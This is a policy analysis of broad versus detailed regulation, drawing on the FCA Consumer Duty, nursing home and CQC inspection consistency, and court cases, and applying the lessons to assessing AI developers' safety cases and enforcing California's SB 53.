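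The FCA explained its Consumer Duty at much greater length than the FSA had explained its principles. Three general rules require firms to act in good faith, avoid causing foreseeable harm, and enable and support customers to pursue their financial objectives. More detailed rules cover products, price and value, customers' understanding, and support. The FCA also published more than 100 pages of guidance, with examples of good and poor practice, a year before the duty took effect. Firms must monitor the results their customers get, and their boards must review the evidence every year.

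Savings accounts show how rules, guidance and supervision work together. The rules require a reasonable relationship between what a customer pays for a product and its benefits, and the guidance explains what a firm should consider when it judges this, but neither sets an interest rate. When the duty began, the FCA told the banks and building societies with the lowest savings rates to justify them by the end of August. The guidance helped these firms prepare their answers, but they had to answer because the FCA had asked.

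The FCA's January 2023 review of larger firms' plans for the Consumer Duty found that some had considered the requirements superficially or were overconfident that their existing processes would be enough. When it later reviewed firms' first annual reports to their boards, the better reports used data to compare outcomes for different groups of customers, while weaker ones drew conclusions without adequate data. Despite long guidance, some firms still described their procedures when the FCA wanted evidence of results, but because the duty required firms to collect that evidence, supervisors could see when it was missing.

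Cost was a common complaint. Before the duty began, the FCA estimated that firms would spend about £0.7 billion to £2.4 billion preparing for it. The broad duty also again created what Black called interpretive risk, even though it came with guidance. Firms worried that the FCA or the Financial Ombudsman Service, which settles customers' complaints, might judge an outcome with hindsight. Wholesale firms, which mainly serve other businesses, were unsure how far the duty applied to them when their products eventually reached ordinary customers.

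The FCA then began to simplify its requirements and guidance. In 2024 it asked which older requirements it could remove now that the duty was in place. In 2025 it stopped expecting each firm to name a board member as "champion" for the duty, began withdrawing old letters and guidance, and promised to clarify how the duty applied to wholesale firms. Cutting old material makes what remains easier to read, but firms that built their systems around the old material must check whether their practices still comply. Many firms told the FCA they were reluctant to make large changes soon after paying for the last ones.

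### AI in British finance

The Consumer Duty became part of the FCA's case for not writing special rules on AI. The FCA argued that its existing rulebook was flexible enough, as Linklaters' *FCA set deadline for giving UK firms more AI guidance* explains. To deliver good outcomes, a firm might, for example, have to tell customers when it uses AI and make sure that its AI systems do not discriminate against vulnerable people. A duty about outcomes applies whether a firm uses a person, a spreadsheet or a language model to make a decision, so the FCA doesn't have to define AI or revise the duty with each new model.

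On January 20, 2026, Parliament's Treasury Committee published *Artificial intelligence in financial services*, which criticised regulators for a "wait-and-see" approach that exposed consumers and the financial system to potentially serious harm. More than 75% of British financial firms were already using AI, according to A&O Shearman's *UK Treasury Committee report expresses concern over current approach to AI*. The committee wanted the FCA to publish comprehensive, practical guidance by the end of 2026 on how existing consumer protection rules applied to AI.

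Under Britain's Senior Managers and Certification Regime, named executives answer for particular parts of a firm. Insurance Journal's *Britain Needs ‘AI Stress Tests’ for Financial Services, Lawmakers Say* (2026) reports that the committee also wanted guidance from the FCA on how much these executives need to understand the AI systems they oversee. The committee recommended that the FCA and the Bank of England test how firms would cope with market shocks triggered by automated systems.

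Suppose a bank uses a language model to advise customers who have fallen behind on their loans. The executive in charge can read the bank's lending policy and question the person who wrote it, but nobody at the bank can fully explain why the model gives a particular answer. The executive might rely on a test of 1,000 past cases, on monthly checks of what happened to customers, or on assurances from the company that supplied the model. The Consumer Duty sets the same aim whichever evidence the executive uses, but it doesn't specify which would be enough if the model had been giving bad advice for six months.

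Guidance can fill this kind of gap without a new duty. The FCA could say what evidence it expects before a firm lets a model deal with customers, how often the firm should check the results, and when relying on a supplier's word is unreasonable. It wouldn't have to explain how language models work or recommend a particular test. Guidance like this should last longer than a list of approved techniques. The FCA might still get it wrong, and some firms would treat the examples as a checklist, but at present each firm's lawyers have to guess what the FCA expects.

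The FCA has preferred to learn by working with firms. In its AI Live Testing programme, selected firms try out AI systems with the regulator's support. A week after the committee's report, it also opened a review, led by Sheldon Mills, of AI's long-term effects on retail finance. The testing programme resembles the discussion that Braithwaite and Black recommend, and officials who have watched a system deal with real customers should be able to write better guidance about it. But firms outside the programme don't hear the FCA's answers directly and depend on what it publishes. Most of them already use the AI systems covered by the committee's question about senior managers.

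## How care inspectors judge broad standards

A firm can predict how a regulator will apply a broad duty only if the regulator's officials apply it in much the same way. Few regulators have checked whether their officials do. *The Politics of Legalism* (Braithwaite and Braithwaite 1995) explains that agencies fear a study might show their judgements to be arbitrary, which defence lawyers could use against them. Inspecting the same place twice is also expensive and disruptive. John and Valerie Braithwaite still ran such a study in Australian nursing homes, and John Braithwaite later drew on it for the theory of legal certainty described earlier.

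### Australia's 31 standards

After a series of scandals and two parliamentary inquiries, the Australian government introduced 31 standards for nursing homes in 1987. Governments, the industry, professionals, unions and consumer groups negotiated the standards, and the wording was broad enough for all of them to accept. One standard required staff to respect residents' dignity, and another required a "homelike environment". Inspectors had 20 pages of guidelines that listed key issues and some things to look for, but no fixed procedure for gathering evidence. Critics dismissed the standards as "motherhood statements". The Braithwaites shared that view at first and expected inspectors to disagree about them.

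To test how consistently inspectors applied the standards, researchers placed an extra inspector in 50 care homes in New South Wales and Victoria during ordinary government inspections. The extra inspector, one of two experienced nurses, worked alongside an official team of two or three but could not discuss the standards with them. Each side then rated the home on every standard as "met", "action required" or "urgent action required". The two sides compared ratings and discussed their differences. They could change their ratings after this discussion and again after the home had responded. The researchers told the nurses to favour homes with problems when choosing which to inspect, since those homes gave them more chances to disagree with the team.

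The two sides gave the same rating for the homelike environment in 88% of homes before they spoke to each other and in 94% afterwards. Their total ratings for each home across all 31 standards had a reliability coefficient of 0.93, where 1 would be perfect consistency, and discussion raised it to 0.96. About half of the disagreements arose because the two sides had collected different information, and half because they interpreted a standard differently.

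High agreement can be partly luck if inspectors give nearly every home the same rating. Suppose that two inspectors each pass 90% of homes at random. They will both pass 81% and both fail 1%, so they will agree on 82% without looking at anything. If each passes half, they will agree on only 50%. A statistic called kappa corrects for this:

Kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

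Agreement of 88% gives a kappa of 0.33 for the lenient inspectors and 0.76 for the stricter ones, so the same percentage can mean mediocre or good agreement. The Australian inspectors were fairly strict. On 12 of the 31 standards, they rated fewer than half of the homes as "met". The two sides agreed about as often on the worse ratings as on "met".

The directors of nursing who ran the homes understood the standards much as the inspectors did. When the researchers asked 410 directors to rate their own homes soon after an inspection, their ratings matched the official ones 92% of the time on average. The directors may already have had some idea of what the inspectors thought, so this figure is weaker evidence than the blind comparison. The broad standards also came with a good deal of shared training, as 93% of directors in Australia had taken a course on them.

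### Several hundred standards in America

American nursing homes had to meet more than 500 federal standards by 1986. Reforms that year cut the number to 357, but a 1987 law added many more. With state requirements included, most inspectors were checking over a thousand.

Braithwaite and Braithwaite compared their results with three American projects. In Wisconsin, state and federal inspectors visited the same 20 homes about a month apart and agreed on only 8% of the 437 deficiencies that either found. In Tennessee, two state teams visited 21 homes with a day between visits, and the second team cited only a quarter of the regulations that the first had cited. Agreement was highest, at 58% of deficiencies, in 13 homes in New York and Massachusetts that two teams inspected at the same time.

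These percentages exaggerate the gap between the countries because they leave out standards that both teams thought a home had met. If two American teams checked 500 standards and each found 20 breaches, eight of them the same, they would share eight of the 32 breaches found, or 25%. The Australian method would put their agreement at 95%, because they would agree on 476 of the 500 standards. Better evidence for a real difference is that the Australian inspectors also agreed on which standards homes had failed. The Braithwaites acknowledged that all the studies were small and flawed, and that their conclusion might be wrong.

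One of the American projects helps to separate the effect of the standards from the quality of the inspectors. Researchers in Wisconsin sent pairs of professionals to rate nine homes against just 11 criteria. The ratings were reasonably consistent, with a reliability coefficient of 0.78, but had little connection with the number of breaches that official inspectors had found. The professionals could evidently agree on which homes gave good care, and the official breach counts measured something else.

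### Why more detail made inspections less reliable

The Braithwaites and their colleagues watched 59 inspections in Australia and 44 in the United States between 1988 and 1993. The American inspectors could not remember hundreds of standards, so they noticed a problem first and then searched for a numbered regulation to put it under. How hard they searched affected whether they recorded one breach or three. They marked the remaining standards as met, often without reading them. One inspector estimated that the staff used about 10% of the state's regulations repeatedly and never used most of the rest.

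Lawmakers had written more regulations partly to limit inspectors' discretion, but the longer list gave inspectors more choice about which regulation to cite. An inspector who wanted to be severe could cite one that the home had breached the year before, making the problem a repeat offence, or could put the same problem under a minor heading to be lenient.

Fixed procedures for gathering evidence had a similar effect. In a New York trial, inspectors were supposed to read the patient's chart to check whether a bedsore was healing. One inspector instead watched a nurse treat the sore and saw that it was getting worse. The evaluators recorded this as a departure from the procedure, although the inspector had reached the right answer. Until 1990, American inspectors also had to choose residents at random. Many cheated, sometimes to include a resident who was plainly suffering, or to save time.

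Australian inspection teams had few enough standards to discuss each one. They listed the positive and negative evidence and collected more where they had none. They then had to explain every rating to the home's managers. When they were unsure what a word such as "privacy" meant, they asked what mattered to the particular resident. Two inspectors can agree on whether residents like their food even if they never agree on what good food is.

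Agreement doesn't make a verdict correct, however. The Braithwaites gave the example of a twelve-inch ruler that is really thirteen inches long. Everyone who uses it gets the same wrong answer. Australian inspectors checked residents' money by asking managers how the accounts worked and asking residents and visitors whether they had problems. Two inspectors who did this would usually agree, and both could miss a fraud that an audit would reveal. American inspectors had to observe staff giving out medicines, and often found error rates of 10% or more. Australian inspections consistently missed such errors. Detailed procedures worked better here, and the Braithwaites recommended that Australia adopt some of them.

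The study also only compared inspectors within two states, and the Braithwaites thought inspectors from different states probably did disagree. They described the Australian consensus as achieved in one small area of regulation "for a very short period of history".

### Oakden and the royal commission

That short period ended when the Aged Care Act 1997 replaced the 31 standards with four, divided into 44 expected outcomes. A new accreditation agency took over the inspections, and homes needed accreditation to keep their government subsidies.

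In 2016 the agency's assessors found that Oakden, a state-run home in Adelaide for older people with severe mental illness or dementia, met all 44 outcomes. The following year South Australia's chief psychiatrist reported neglect, rough handling and excessive use of restraints there, and the state closed it. After the scandal became public, assessors had returned and found that Oakden failed many of the outcomes it had recently passed.

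The standards had changed less than the inspection system. The 44 outcomes were still broad, and "homelike" or "dignified" care was no harder to recognise. But a different body now inspected homes, homes knew in advance when a re-accreditation audit was due, and the main decision was whether to renew a home's accreditation. The 1995 findings concerned different inspectors working in a different way, so Oakden doesn't refute them. It does show that a full set of passes can mean little when inspectors rely too heavily on what managers show them. Many of Oakden's residents could not easily complain, so their families and the staff were especially important sources.

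Australia's Royal Commission into Aged Care Quality and Safety reported in 2021 that substandard care was widespread. It criticised both the regulator and the providers, and called for an urgent review of the standards, which the government had already rewritten in 2019. A new Aged Care Act took effect in November 2025 with seven strengthened standards, longer guidance on how to meet them, and stronger powers for the regulator. If care improves, it will be hard to tell which of these changes was responsible because they were made together.

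### England's single assessment framework

England's Care Quality Commission (CQC), which inspects hospitals, doctors' surgeries, care homes and home care agencies, later moved toward short, broad standards too. It asks whether each service is safe, effective, caring, responsive and well led, and rates most services as outstanding, good, requires improvement or inadequate. Its inspectors used to have separate questions and prompts for different kinds of service, and descriptions of what care looked like at each rating. According to CQC's *Assessing quality and performance*, 34 "quality statements" replaced all of these. *Our new single assessment framework* gave simplicity as one reason, and said the statements would reduce duplication among CQC's four older frameworks.

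CQC began introducing the framework in November 2023. In May 2024, Penelope Dash began reviewing CQC, and she spoke to about 300 people inside and outside it. *Review into the operational effectiveness of the Care Quality Commission* (Dash, 2024) found that CQC had described good care for each statement but had not clearly described the other ratings. The chief executive of one hospital trust asked what outstanding care looked like and answered, "We don't have it." Some inspectors struggled to explain the definitions they were meant to apply, and some lacked guidance on how to inspect.

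Many providers complained of inconsistent ratings. An executive at a large care company said one of its homes could be rated "outstanding" and another "requires improvement" because of something as small as signage. Companies with many sites told Dash that their weaker services sometimes received better ratings than their stronger ones. These companies can compare ratings across their own homes, but they also have an interest in disputing the bad ones. Dash relied on interviews and CQC's records rather than paired blind inspections like those in the Australian study, so the review can't show how often two inspectors would have disagreed. It also noted that inconsistency was an old complaint at CQC, which the earlier descriptions of each rating had not fixed.

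Mike Richards, who had been CQC's first chief inspector of hospitals, examined the framework in a second review, *Review of CQC's single assessment framework and its implementation* (CQC, 2024). Richards found that the 34 statements covered much the same topics as before. The bigger change was that, to reach a rating, inspectors now had to score up to six kinds of evidence for each statement, such as observations or feedback from staff, from one to four. These scores are consistent only if every inspector knows what separates a two from a three. If all six kinds of evidence applied to all 34 statements, CQC would have needed 816 descriptions to define every score, compared with 20 to describe four ratings for each of the five main questions. It would also have had to vary the 816 descriptions for different services.

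The scoring could also produce misleading results. Around 10% of assessments under the framework gave a "good" rating to a service that had broken a regulation. Under the old method, a service in breach of a fundamental standard could not be rated good. That precise rule, within a system of broad judgement, prevented good scores elsewhere from cancelling out a serious failure.

CQC's staff also compared about 150 doctors' surgeries inspected under the old method with about 150 inspected under the new one, and found major differences between the two groups' ratings. Since the groups contained different surgeries, the comparison can't separate the effect of the method from differences in the quality of care.

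### Computers, reorganisation and lost specialists

CQC introduced the framework, brought in new computer systems and reorganised its inspectors in the same year. One of its senior executives described this combination to Dash as "bonkers".

The framework can't explain most of the fall in inspections. CQC carried out about 15,800 in 2019–20 and 6,700 in 2023–24, but it used the framework for only the last few months of 2023–24. It had paused routine inspections in March 2020 because of the pandemic and never returned to its former pace. By July 2024 the average rating was 3.9 years old, and CQC estimated that it had never rated 19% of the places it could inspect. After a rating of "requires improvement", a service waited an average of 360 days for another inspection, up from 142 in 2015. A family comparing two care homes might have been relying on ratings made years apart, even if inspectors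 had judged both homes consistently.

In use, the framework made the computer problems worse. Inspectors had to upload evidence separately for each statement, which could delay a report by months. One person told Richards, "It takes longer to look at less." Inspectors completed only 1,379 assessments under the framework between December 2023 and September 2024.

The reorganisation probably affected the quality of judgements more. CQC had separate departments for hospitals, doctors' surgeries and social care, but in 2023 it merged their inspectors into local teams. An inspector who specialised in care homes might now have to inspect a mental health service. Experienced specialists can often manage with a vague standard because they have seen many services and know what their colleagues would accept. An inspector who is new to the field needs a written description much more, and CQC had removed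 the descriptions at about the same time.

Richards concluded that the effects of the three changes were hard to separate. Most of the CQC staff he met wanted to reverse the reorganisation first. Richards had helped run the older system and so may have favoured it, but Dash independently reached similar conclusions.

CQC's recovery offers a rough test, because it restored the specialist teams before it replaced the framework. By November 2025, CQC had four chief inspectors, had grouped its inspectors by field again, and had cleared nearly all of the roughly 500 reports that were stuck at the start of the year. CQC reported completing 50% more assessments that November than a year earlier. The quality statements were still in use, so they did not prevent faster work. CQC's *Rebuilding our regulatory approach and digital services* reported more than 9,646 completed assessments by late August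 2026, ahead of the target of 9,000 set in April 2025. If the count began when CQC set the target, that is about 6,800 a year, still less than half the number in 2019–20.

In *Our initial response to our public consultation* (2026), CQC also promised to restore descriptions of all four ratings, write separate frameworks for each main type of service, and give inspectors more guidance and training. It will drop the scores, and inspectors will use their judgement to give one rating for each of the five main questions. About 95% of respondents supported each change to the framework. The draft frameworks list three to seven "key lines of enquiry" under each main question, or 15 to 35 in total, so the number of topics may hardly change.

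CQC was still testing these drafts in August 2026, and it is too early to know whether they make ratings more consistent. NHS Alliance's *Rebuilding trust in the CQC* (2026), a survey of leaders of hospital and other health service trusts, found in November that they still faced many of the problems described in the 2024 reviews. Some said that their relationships with inspectors had improved and that reports came faster.

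Australia did well with little written guidance, while England did badly after removing some. These results seem to conflict, but the purpose of the guidance helps reconcile them. American procedures specified which records inspectors should read and whom they should interview, which hindered good judgement. CQC's old guidance in England described what different levels of care looked like. Australian inspectors and managers had learned much of this through training and discussion, but their English counterparts had fewer chances to do so after the reorganisation.

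### Assessing a developer's safety case

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. The Model Reports that developers send to the EU's AI Office serve a similar purpose. An official who reads one has to make the same kind of judgement as a care inspector, for example about whether a safety margin is wide enough or a test was thorough.

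The Australian method of checking agreement would work for AI safety cases. Two assessors could judge the same case separately, record their reasons and only then compare them. The regulator could use those reasons to tell which disagreements guidance can fix. If one assessor thinks a 10% safety margin is enough and the other wants 30%, the regulator can publish the margin it expects, but if only one noticed that the testers had used an outdated version of the model, the regulator needs more time or better staff. Illinois could do the same by asking a second independent auditor to reassess a few developers without seeing the first report.

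Assessors of AI safety cases would also benefit from a short list of broad questions, each with the evidence that would count for and against the developer, and from the freedom to pursue anything suspicious. CQC's experience suggests adding descriptions of strong, weak and unacceptable answers, and a few failures that good work elsewhere cannot offset. For example, a regulator might reject any safety case in which the developer had not tested the version it planned to release.

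Agreement would be easier to measure than to interpret, however. CQC can rate about 40,900 locations, including thousands of care homes that do roughly the same work. Inspectors can therefore compare one home with hundreds of others, and the regulator can estimate how often its inspectors disagree. But only a handful of companies develop frontier models. Two assessors who would agree on only 55% of safety cases in the long run would still agree on all of the first five about one time in 20. Assessors with a long-run rate of 94% would agree on 50 out of 50 about as often. A developer may release many models, but if two versions of the same model have nearly the same safety case, a regulator learns little more from assessing both than from assessing one.

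Developers also use different methods and set their own risk thresholds, so two assessors reading different companies' reports may reach different verdicts for good reasons. Invented safety cases, like those in the experiment suggested earlier, would give assessors more practice and show a regulator where assessors' standards differ. A regulator could also compare how assessors judge smaller questions that recur in every safety case, such as whether testers tried hard enough to draw out a dangerous ability. But assessors who agree on every part might still disagree about whether the whole argument justifies a release.

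Care inspectors can also find out whether their judgements were right, which AI assessors can't do by practising on invented cases. Inspectors can ask residents how they are treated, look at a bedsore, and come back in four months to see whether it has healed. Someone who approves a frontier model may never learn whether the judgement was sound, because a model with a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe will usually not cause one. Assessors could approve weak safety cases for years and take the absence of disasters as proof of their skill.

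Assessors of frontier AI are therefore at greater risk of agreeing on a wrong answer. Two assessors who read the same Model Report start with the same information, chosen by the developer, and are likely to miss the same things. To get accurate verdicts, a regulator would need some assessors to test the model, question the developer's staff and read the internal records, even though they would then probably disagree more often with colleagues who had read only the report.

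## What courts do with a broad duty

A firm that disputes an assessor's verdict can usually go to court. A judge must then decide what a broad duty required, often years after the event and with little knowledge of the field. Two well-known cases had opposite outcomes. In 2011 British banks failed to stop a regulator from using general principles to demand more than its detailed rules did. In 2021 an American hospital escaped a $4.3 million penalty because the regulator had demanded more than the wording of its rules required.

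### Payment protection insurance

Payment protection insurance (PPI) covers a borrower's loan repayments if, for example, the borrower becomes unable to work. British banks sold it widely and profitably alongside loans, and tens of thousands of customers complained about how it was sold. The Financial Ombudsman Service upheld 89% of the PPI complaints it received in the year to March 2009.

In August 2010 the FSA published a policy statement telling firms how to handle these complaints. It also published an open letter listing common failings in past sales and linking each to the principles or rules it usually breached. If a sale was substantially flawed, the firm had to assume the customer would not have bought the policy, unless there was evidence to the contrary. The British Bankers' Association asked the High Court to declare the policy statement unlawful, and lost in *British Bankers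 Association v The Financial Services Authority* (Ouseley, 2011).

The banks argued, in part, that because customers could not sue for a breach of the FSA's principles, a breach could not lead to compensation by any other route. Ouseley held that the bar applied only to lawsuits. The ombudsman had a statutory duty to decide what was fair and reasonable, and would break the law by ignoring the principles. The FSA had barred lawsuits because it wanted to control how the principles were interpreted rather than leave that to courts in private disputes.

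The banks also argued that principles could not add to detailed rules on the same subject. In a face-to-face sale, the rules required the seller to provide a written summary of the policy and tell the customer to read it, but they didn't cover the rest of the sales talk. Suppose a customer paid £2,000 up front for five years of cover and repaid the loan after one year. The customer might expect £1,600 back, but under a common type of policy the refund was not proportional to the time left. The FSA faulted sellers who had not made this clear, and said that written information alone was not enough in a mainly spoken sale.

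Ouseley agreed that this went further than the rules, but held that it was lawful. The principles were "the ever present substrata to which the specific rules are added", so a firm always had to comply with both. The FSA accepted that a principle could not contradict a rule, but the open letter did not require sellers to do anything a rule prohibited.

The FSA's guidance helped it win. Its Handbook had long stated that the detailed rules did not cover everything the principles required, so the banks would have needed very clear wording in the rules to show otherwise. The FSA also gave examples of conduct that the detailed rules did not address. For example, no specific insurance rule prohibited selling a policy to someone the seller knew could never claim on it. If detailed rules displaced the principles, the FSA would have had to foresee and prohibit every such practice.

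The banks also claimed that the FSA was applying stricter standards than those in force when they made the sales, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons. Ouseley noted that the principles had covered insurance sales since the FSA began regulating them in 2005, and doubted that its approach had changed. A later document could therefore explain what an existing duty had always required. But a bank that had trained its staff on the detailed rules in 2006 would have found it hard to tell whether the document was explaining an old duty or adding a new one. After the banks sued, the FSA clarified that the listed failings usually involved a breach, but that firms still had to consider the circumstances of each sale.

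The judgment has limits as a precedent. The banks did not pursue an argument that the principles were too uncertain to enforce, so Ouseley did not have to decide that question. Ouseley also held that the ombudsman must give adequate reasons when ruling against a firm that had followed the detailed rules.

Fountain Court Chambers' *FSA wins landmark judicial review on PPI mis-selling* (2011) put the estimated cost of the FSA's measures to the industry at between £1.1 billion and £3.2 billion. The banks did not appeal. Firms paid £38.3 billion between January 2011 and the end of 2019, according to the FCA's *Monthly PPI refunds and compensation*, or about twelve times the higher estimate. Many complaints would have succeeded without the judgment, but the FCA recorded a significant increase in payments after it. Misreading a one-sentence principle became extremely expensive because the banks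 had used the same sales methods with a very large number of customers.

### M.D. Anderson's unencrypted devices

The American Security Rule, which the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) wrote in 2003, requires hospitals, insurers and similar organisations to protect electronic health records. Everyone must meet the detailed requirements labelled "required". Others are "addressable", which means an organisation must meet them if doing so is reasonable and appropriate in its circumstances. If it isn't, the organisation must record why and adopt an equivalent alternative if that is reasonable and appropriate. This resembles the comply-or-explain approach of Britain's corporate governance code, except that the organisation keeps its explanation on file for the regulator instead of publishing it for shareholders.

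Encryption is addressable, and the M.D. Anderson Cancer Center in Texas had decided that it was appropriate, so the center had to "implement a mechanism" to encrypt patient data. In 2012 a thief stole an unencrypted laptop with data on 29,021 people, and a trainee lost an unencrypted memory stick with data on more than 2,000. In 2013 a visiting researcher lost another unencrypted memory stick, with data on nearly 3,600. HHS imposed a penalty of $4,348,000, which M.D. Anderson challenged in the Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court.

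The court cancelled the penalty in *University of Texas M.D. Anderson Cancer Center v. HHS* (Oldham, 2021). M.D. Anderson had a policy requiring staff to encrypt portable devices, and it gave them an encryption tool and training. The court held that this met the regulation's requirement for "a mechanism", because the regulation did not specify how effective the mechanism had to be. Oldham gave the example of an organisation that paid for military-grade encryption of a million memory sticks. On HHS's reading, the organisation would be in breach if a factory worker accidentally missed three and somebody stole them.

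*Why this case doesn't mean game over for HIPAA data security enforcement*, an article from the privacy professionals' association IAPP, objected that the regulation required M.D. Anderson to "implement" a mechanism, not just have one. The administrative judge who first heard the case had found only "half-hearted and incomplete efforts", and M.D. Anderson began encrypting its laptops in large numbers only after the theft. The objection is good because a written policy does little if most laptops remain unencrypted. But HHS had argued for something close to a guarantee that no device would ever be exposed. It could have written a requirement between these two readings, one for reasonably effective encryption. A post on TeachPrivacy, a privacy and security blog, likewise said the court had found real flaws in HHS's approach but overreached in places.

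HHS had also treated similar cases differently. It imposed no penalty on another hospital, Cedars-Sinai, after a burglar stole an employee's unencrypted laptop with data on more than 33,000 patients. HHS's administrative judge refused to compare the cases, and the agency's lawyers told the court only that HHS considered each case on its facts. Oldham answered that an agency must "treat like cases alike" or explain why it has not, because otherwise it could spare its friends and punish its enemies.

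Two further errors concerned other parts of the law. HHS had penalized M.D. Anderson for "disclosing" data but had not shown that anyone outside the hospital received it. It had also capped penalties at $1.5 million a year for each type of violation, although Congress had set the cap at $100,000 for violations of this kind. HHS conceded during the case that it could not defend a penalty above $450,000, so a much narrower judgment would still have removed about 90% of the penalty.

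### Why HHS wants to abolish "addressable"

In 2013 a commenter on an earlier revision asked HHS to drop the word "addressable" because it was ambiguous. HHS refused, fearing the change would make the rule less flexible. It changed its mind in *HIPAA Security Rule to Strengthen the Cybersecurity of Electronic Protected Health Information* (2025), a proposal to make the requirements compulsory, with limited exceptions. HHS wrote that its investigations had found organisations treating "addressable" as "optional", despite its published explanations.

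The proposal would also reverse the court's reading of "mechanism". HHS would define "implement" to mean that a safeguard is in effect throughout an organisation and works as expected. It would add the term "deploy" to make clear that having a written policy on encryption does not count as encrypting the data.

HHS's evidence suggests that the wording explains only part of the problem. In 2016 and 2017 it audited 166 healthcare organisations and insurers and 41 of their contractors. Only 14% of the organisations and insurers and 17% of the contractors were substantially meeting their duty to analyse risks, and 94% and 88% respectively failed to manage those risks adequately. Both duties were already "required", so a misunderstanding of "addressable" can't explain those failures. HHS also blamed low spending and managers who knew little about cybersecurity. Clearer wording should make penalties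 easier to defend, but it won't give organisations more money to spend on security.

The proposal is not yet final. McDermott's *Final action on HIPAA Security Rule modifications now projected for July 2027* (2026) reported in July 2026 that the government had moved it to a list of long-term actions. The projected date would be fourteen years after HHS was told that the word it now proposes to remove was ambiguous. Clark Hill's *HHS Moves HIPAA Security Rule Overhaul to Long-Term Agenda* (2026) noted that such dates are planning estimates, not binding deadlines. Until HHS finalizes the change, the 2003 categories remain in force, as its *HIPAA Security Rule NPRM* confirms.

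### Fair notice and vagueness

The US Constitution limits the government's power to punish people under an unclear law. Under the vagueness doctrine, a court can strike down a law that doesn't give ordinary people a fair chance to know what it prohibits, or that is so open-ended that officials can enforce it as they please. Fair notice is a related but narrower defence, which prevents officials from punishing a firm under an interpretation the firm had no reasonable way to foresee, even when the law itself is valid.

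Courts apply these limits less strictly to civil regulation of business than to criminal law. In *Village of Hoffman Estates v. Flipside* (1982), the Supreme Court reasoned that businesses can be expected to study the relevant law and may be able to ask regulators what it means. This reasoning applies less well to California's SB 53, because no official has a clear mandate to answer questions about what a framework must contain.

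Two cases show how courts decide whether a company had fair notice of what a broad rule required. In *FCC v. Fox Television Stations* (2012), the broadcasting regulator had tightened its indecency policy and applied it to isolated swear words and a brief nude scene that networks had aired before the change. The Supreme Court set the findings aside because the broadcasters had not had fair notice. In *FTC v. Wyndham* (2015), a hotel company that hackers had breached three times argued that a ban on "unfair" business practices did not tell it what security it needed. A federal appeals court rejected the argument. It held that the company needed fair notice only of what the statute could require, and that a data security guide the Federal Trade Commission published in 2007 could have helped it recognise that its security might fall short of the law.

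The guide in *Wyndham* was not binding, but it made it harder for the company to claim that it lacked notice. Guidance can also help a firm's defense. If an agency publishes one reading and then punishes a firm under a stricter one, the published reading becomes the firm's best evidence that it lacked notice.

### The weight of agency guidance

For forty years, federal courts generally accepted an agency's reasonable interpretation of an ambiguous statute it administered. The Supreme Court ended this practice, known as *Chevron* deference, in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024). Judges must now decide for themselves what a statute means. But Congress can still give an agency power to define a term or fill in details, and a court then checks mainly whether the agency stayed within that power.

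*Loper Bright* changed less for guidance than for formal regulations. The Supreme Court had already held in 2000 that opinion letters, policy statements and manuals did not qualify for *Chevron* deference. Under *Skidmore v. Swift* (1944), they have only the power to persuade. A judge considers how thoroughly the agency studied the question, how good its reasoning is, and whether its position has been consistent. The judge may give considerable weight to a carefully argued document that the agency has followed for ten years, but will give little to a position that its lawyers adopt during a lawsuit.

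Under *Kisor v. Wilkie* (2019), a court may defer to an agency's interpretation of its own regulation only if the regulation is still genuinely ambiguous after the court has tried all the usual methods of interpretation. In the M.D. Anderson case, HHS never argued that its regulation was ambiguous, so Judge Oldham gave the agency's reading no special weight.

These are federal doctrines, and *Loper Bright* does not bind state courts interpreting state law. California's courts use an approach close to *Skidmore*, in which the weight of an agency's reading depends on its expertise, care and consistency. California also usually prohibits state agencies from enforcing general guidelines they have not adopted through formal rulemaking. Courts don't defer to such guidelines, which lawyers call "underground regulations".

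### Proving a breach of SB 53

To penalise a developer for departing from its framework, California's attorney general would have to show that it was a large frontier developer, that its framework contained a particular commitment at the time, and that it broke that commitment. The attorney general would not have to prove harm. If both sides agreed on the facts, as they might in a dispute like the one over GPT-5.3-Codex, the case would depend almost entirely on what the commitment meant.

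A framework is an unusual document for a court to interpret, because a private company writes it and a statute makes it enforceable. The attorney general could borrow the contract-law rule that courts may resolve an ambiguity against the drafter. The developer would reply that the state is seeking a penalty rather than enforcing an agreement, and that courts traditionally interpret penalties narrowly. It could also argue that it lacked fair notice, but that argument would be weaker than the one in *Fox*, because the developer chose the words and could have clarified them at any time. Old versions of the framework, internal emails and the developer's treatment of earlier models could all show what it had understood the commitment to mean.

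The M.D. Anderson judgment would not bind a California court, but its reasoning could help either side. A developer that promised to run three named tests before release would find it hard to defend running only two. But if it promised only to "implement safeguards" against theft of a model's weights, it could argue that any safeguard, however weak, was enough.

The British banks could not escape in this way because the FSA's principles applied whatever the detailed rules required. SB 53 has no equivalent duty to keep catastrophic risk at a reasonable level. A developer that satisfies the letter of its framework has generally met its duty to follow it, even if it has defeated the framework's purpose. Guidance can't create that duty, because it can only interpret existing duties.

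Guidance could still help the attorney general enforce the duties that SB 53 does contain. Suppose the office explained in January, with examples and reasons, what it considered a "material" change to a framework, and a developer made such a change in June without publishing it. The developer could hardly claim surprise, and a judge would have a reasoned text to consider. If the office first published the explanation in July, after the dispute had begun, it would look like an argument made for the case. A court might disregard even the January text if it considered it an underground regulation. New York's new office can avoid that problem by using its power to issue regulations.

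Publishing guidance would also restrict the attorney general. If the examples were too lenient, developers would rely on them, and a court would be reluctant to penalise a company for doing what the state's chief lawyer had described as acceptable. The duty to treat like cases alike mainly limits agencies that impose their own penalties, whereas California's attorney general has to ask a court to impose them. But with so few frontier developers, any differences in treatment would be obvious, and published criteria would make such differences easier to justify.

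### Industry custom and "reasonable"

When a law or framework uses the word "reasonable", courts often look at what other companies do. Curl describes how this could work under another California law, SB 243, which requires chatbot companies to take "reasonable measures" to stop their products from producing sexually explicit material for minors. If most companies filter such material the same way, it will be hard to persuade a judge that the law requires more, especially when a company can argue that doing more would raise its costs or make its product worse. Companies that know this have less reason to go beyond the usual practice.

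Judges rely on custom because it is easy to prove, it shows that a precaution is practical, and a company can usually find out about it in advance. A judge who has never tested an AI model may have no other standard that both sides would accept. The FSA's lawyers expected the same difficulty with RBS, whose thin checks on ABN AMRO were typical of contested takeovers.

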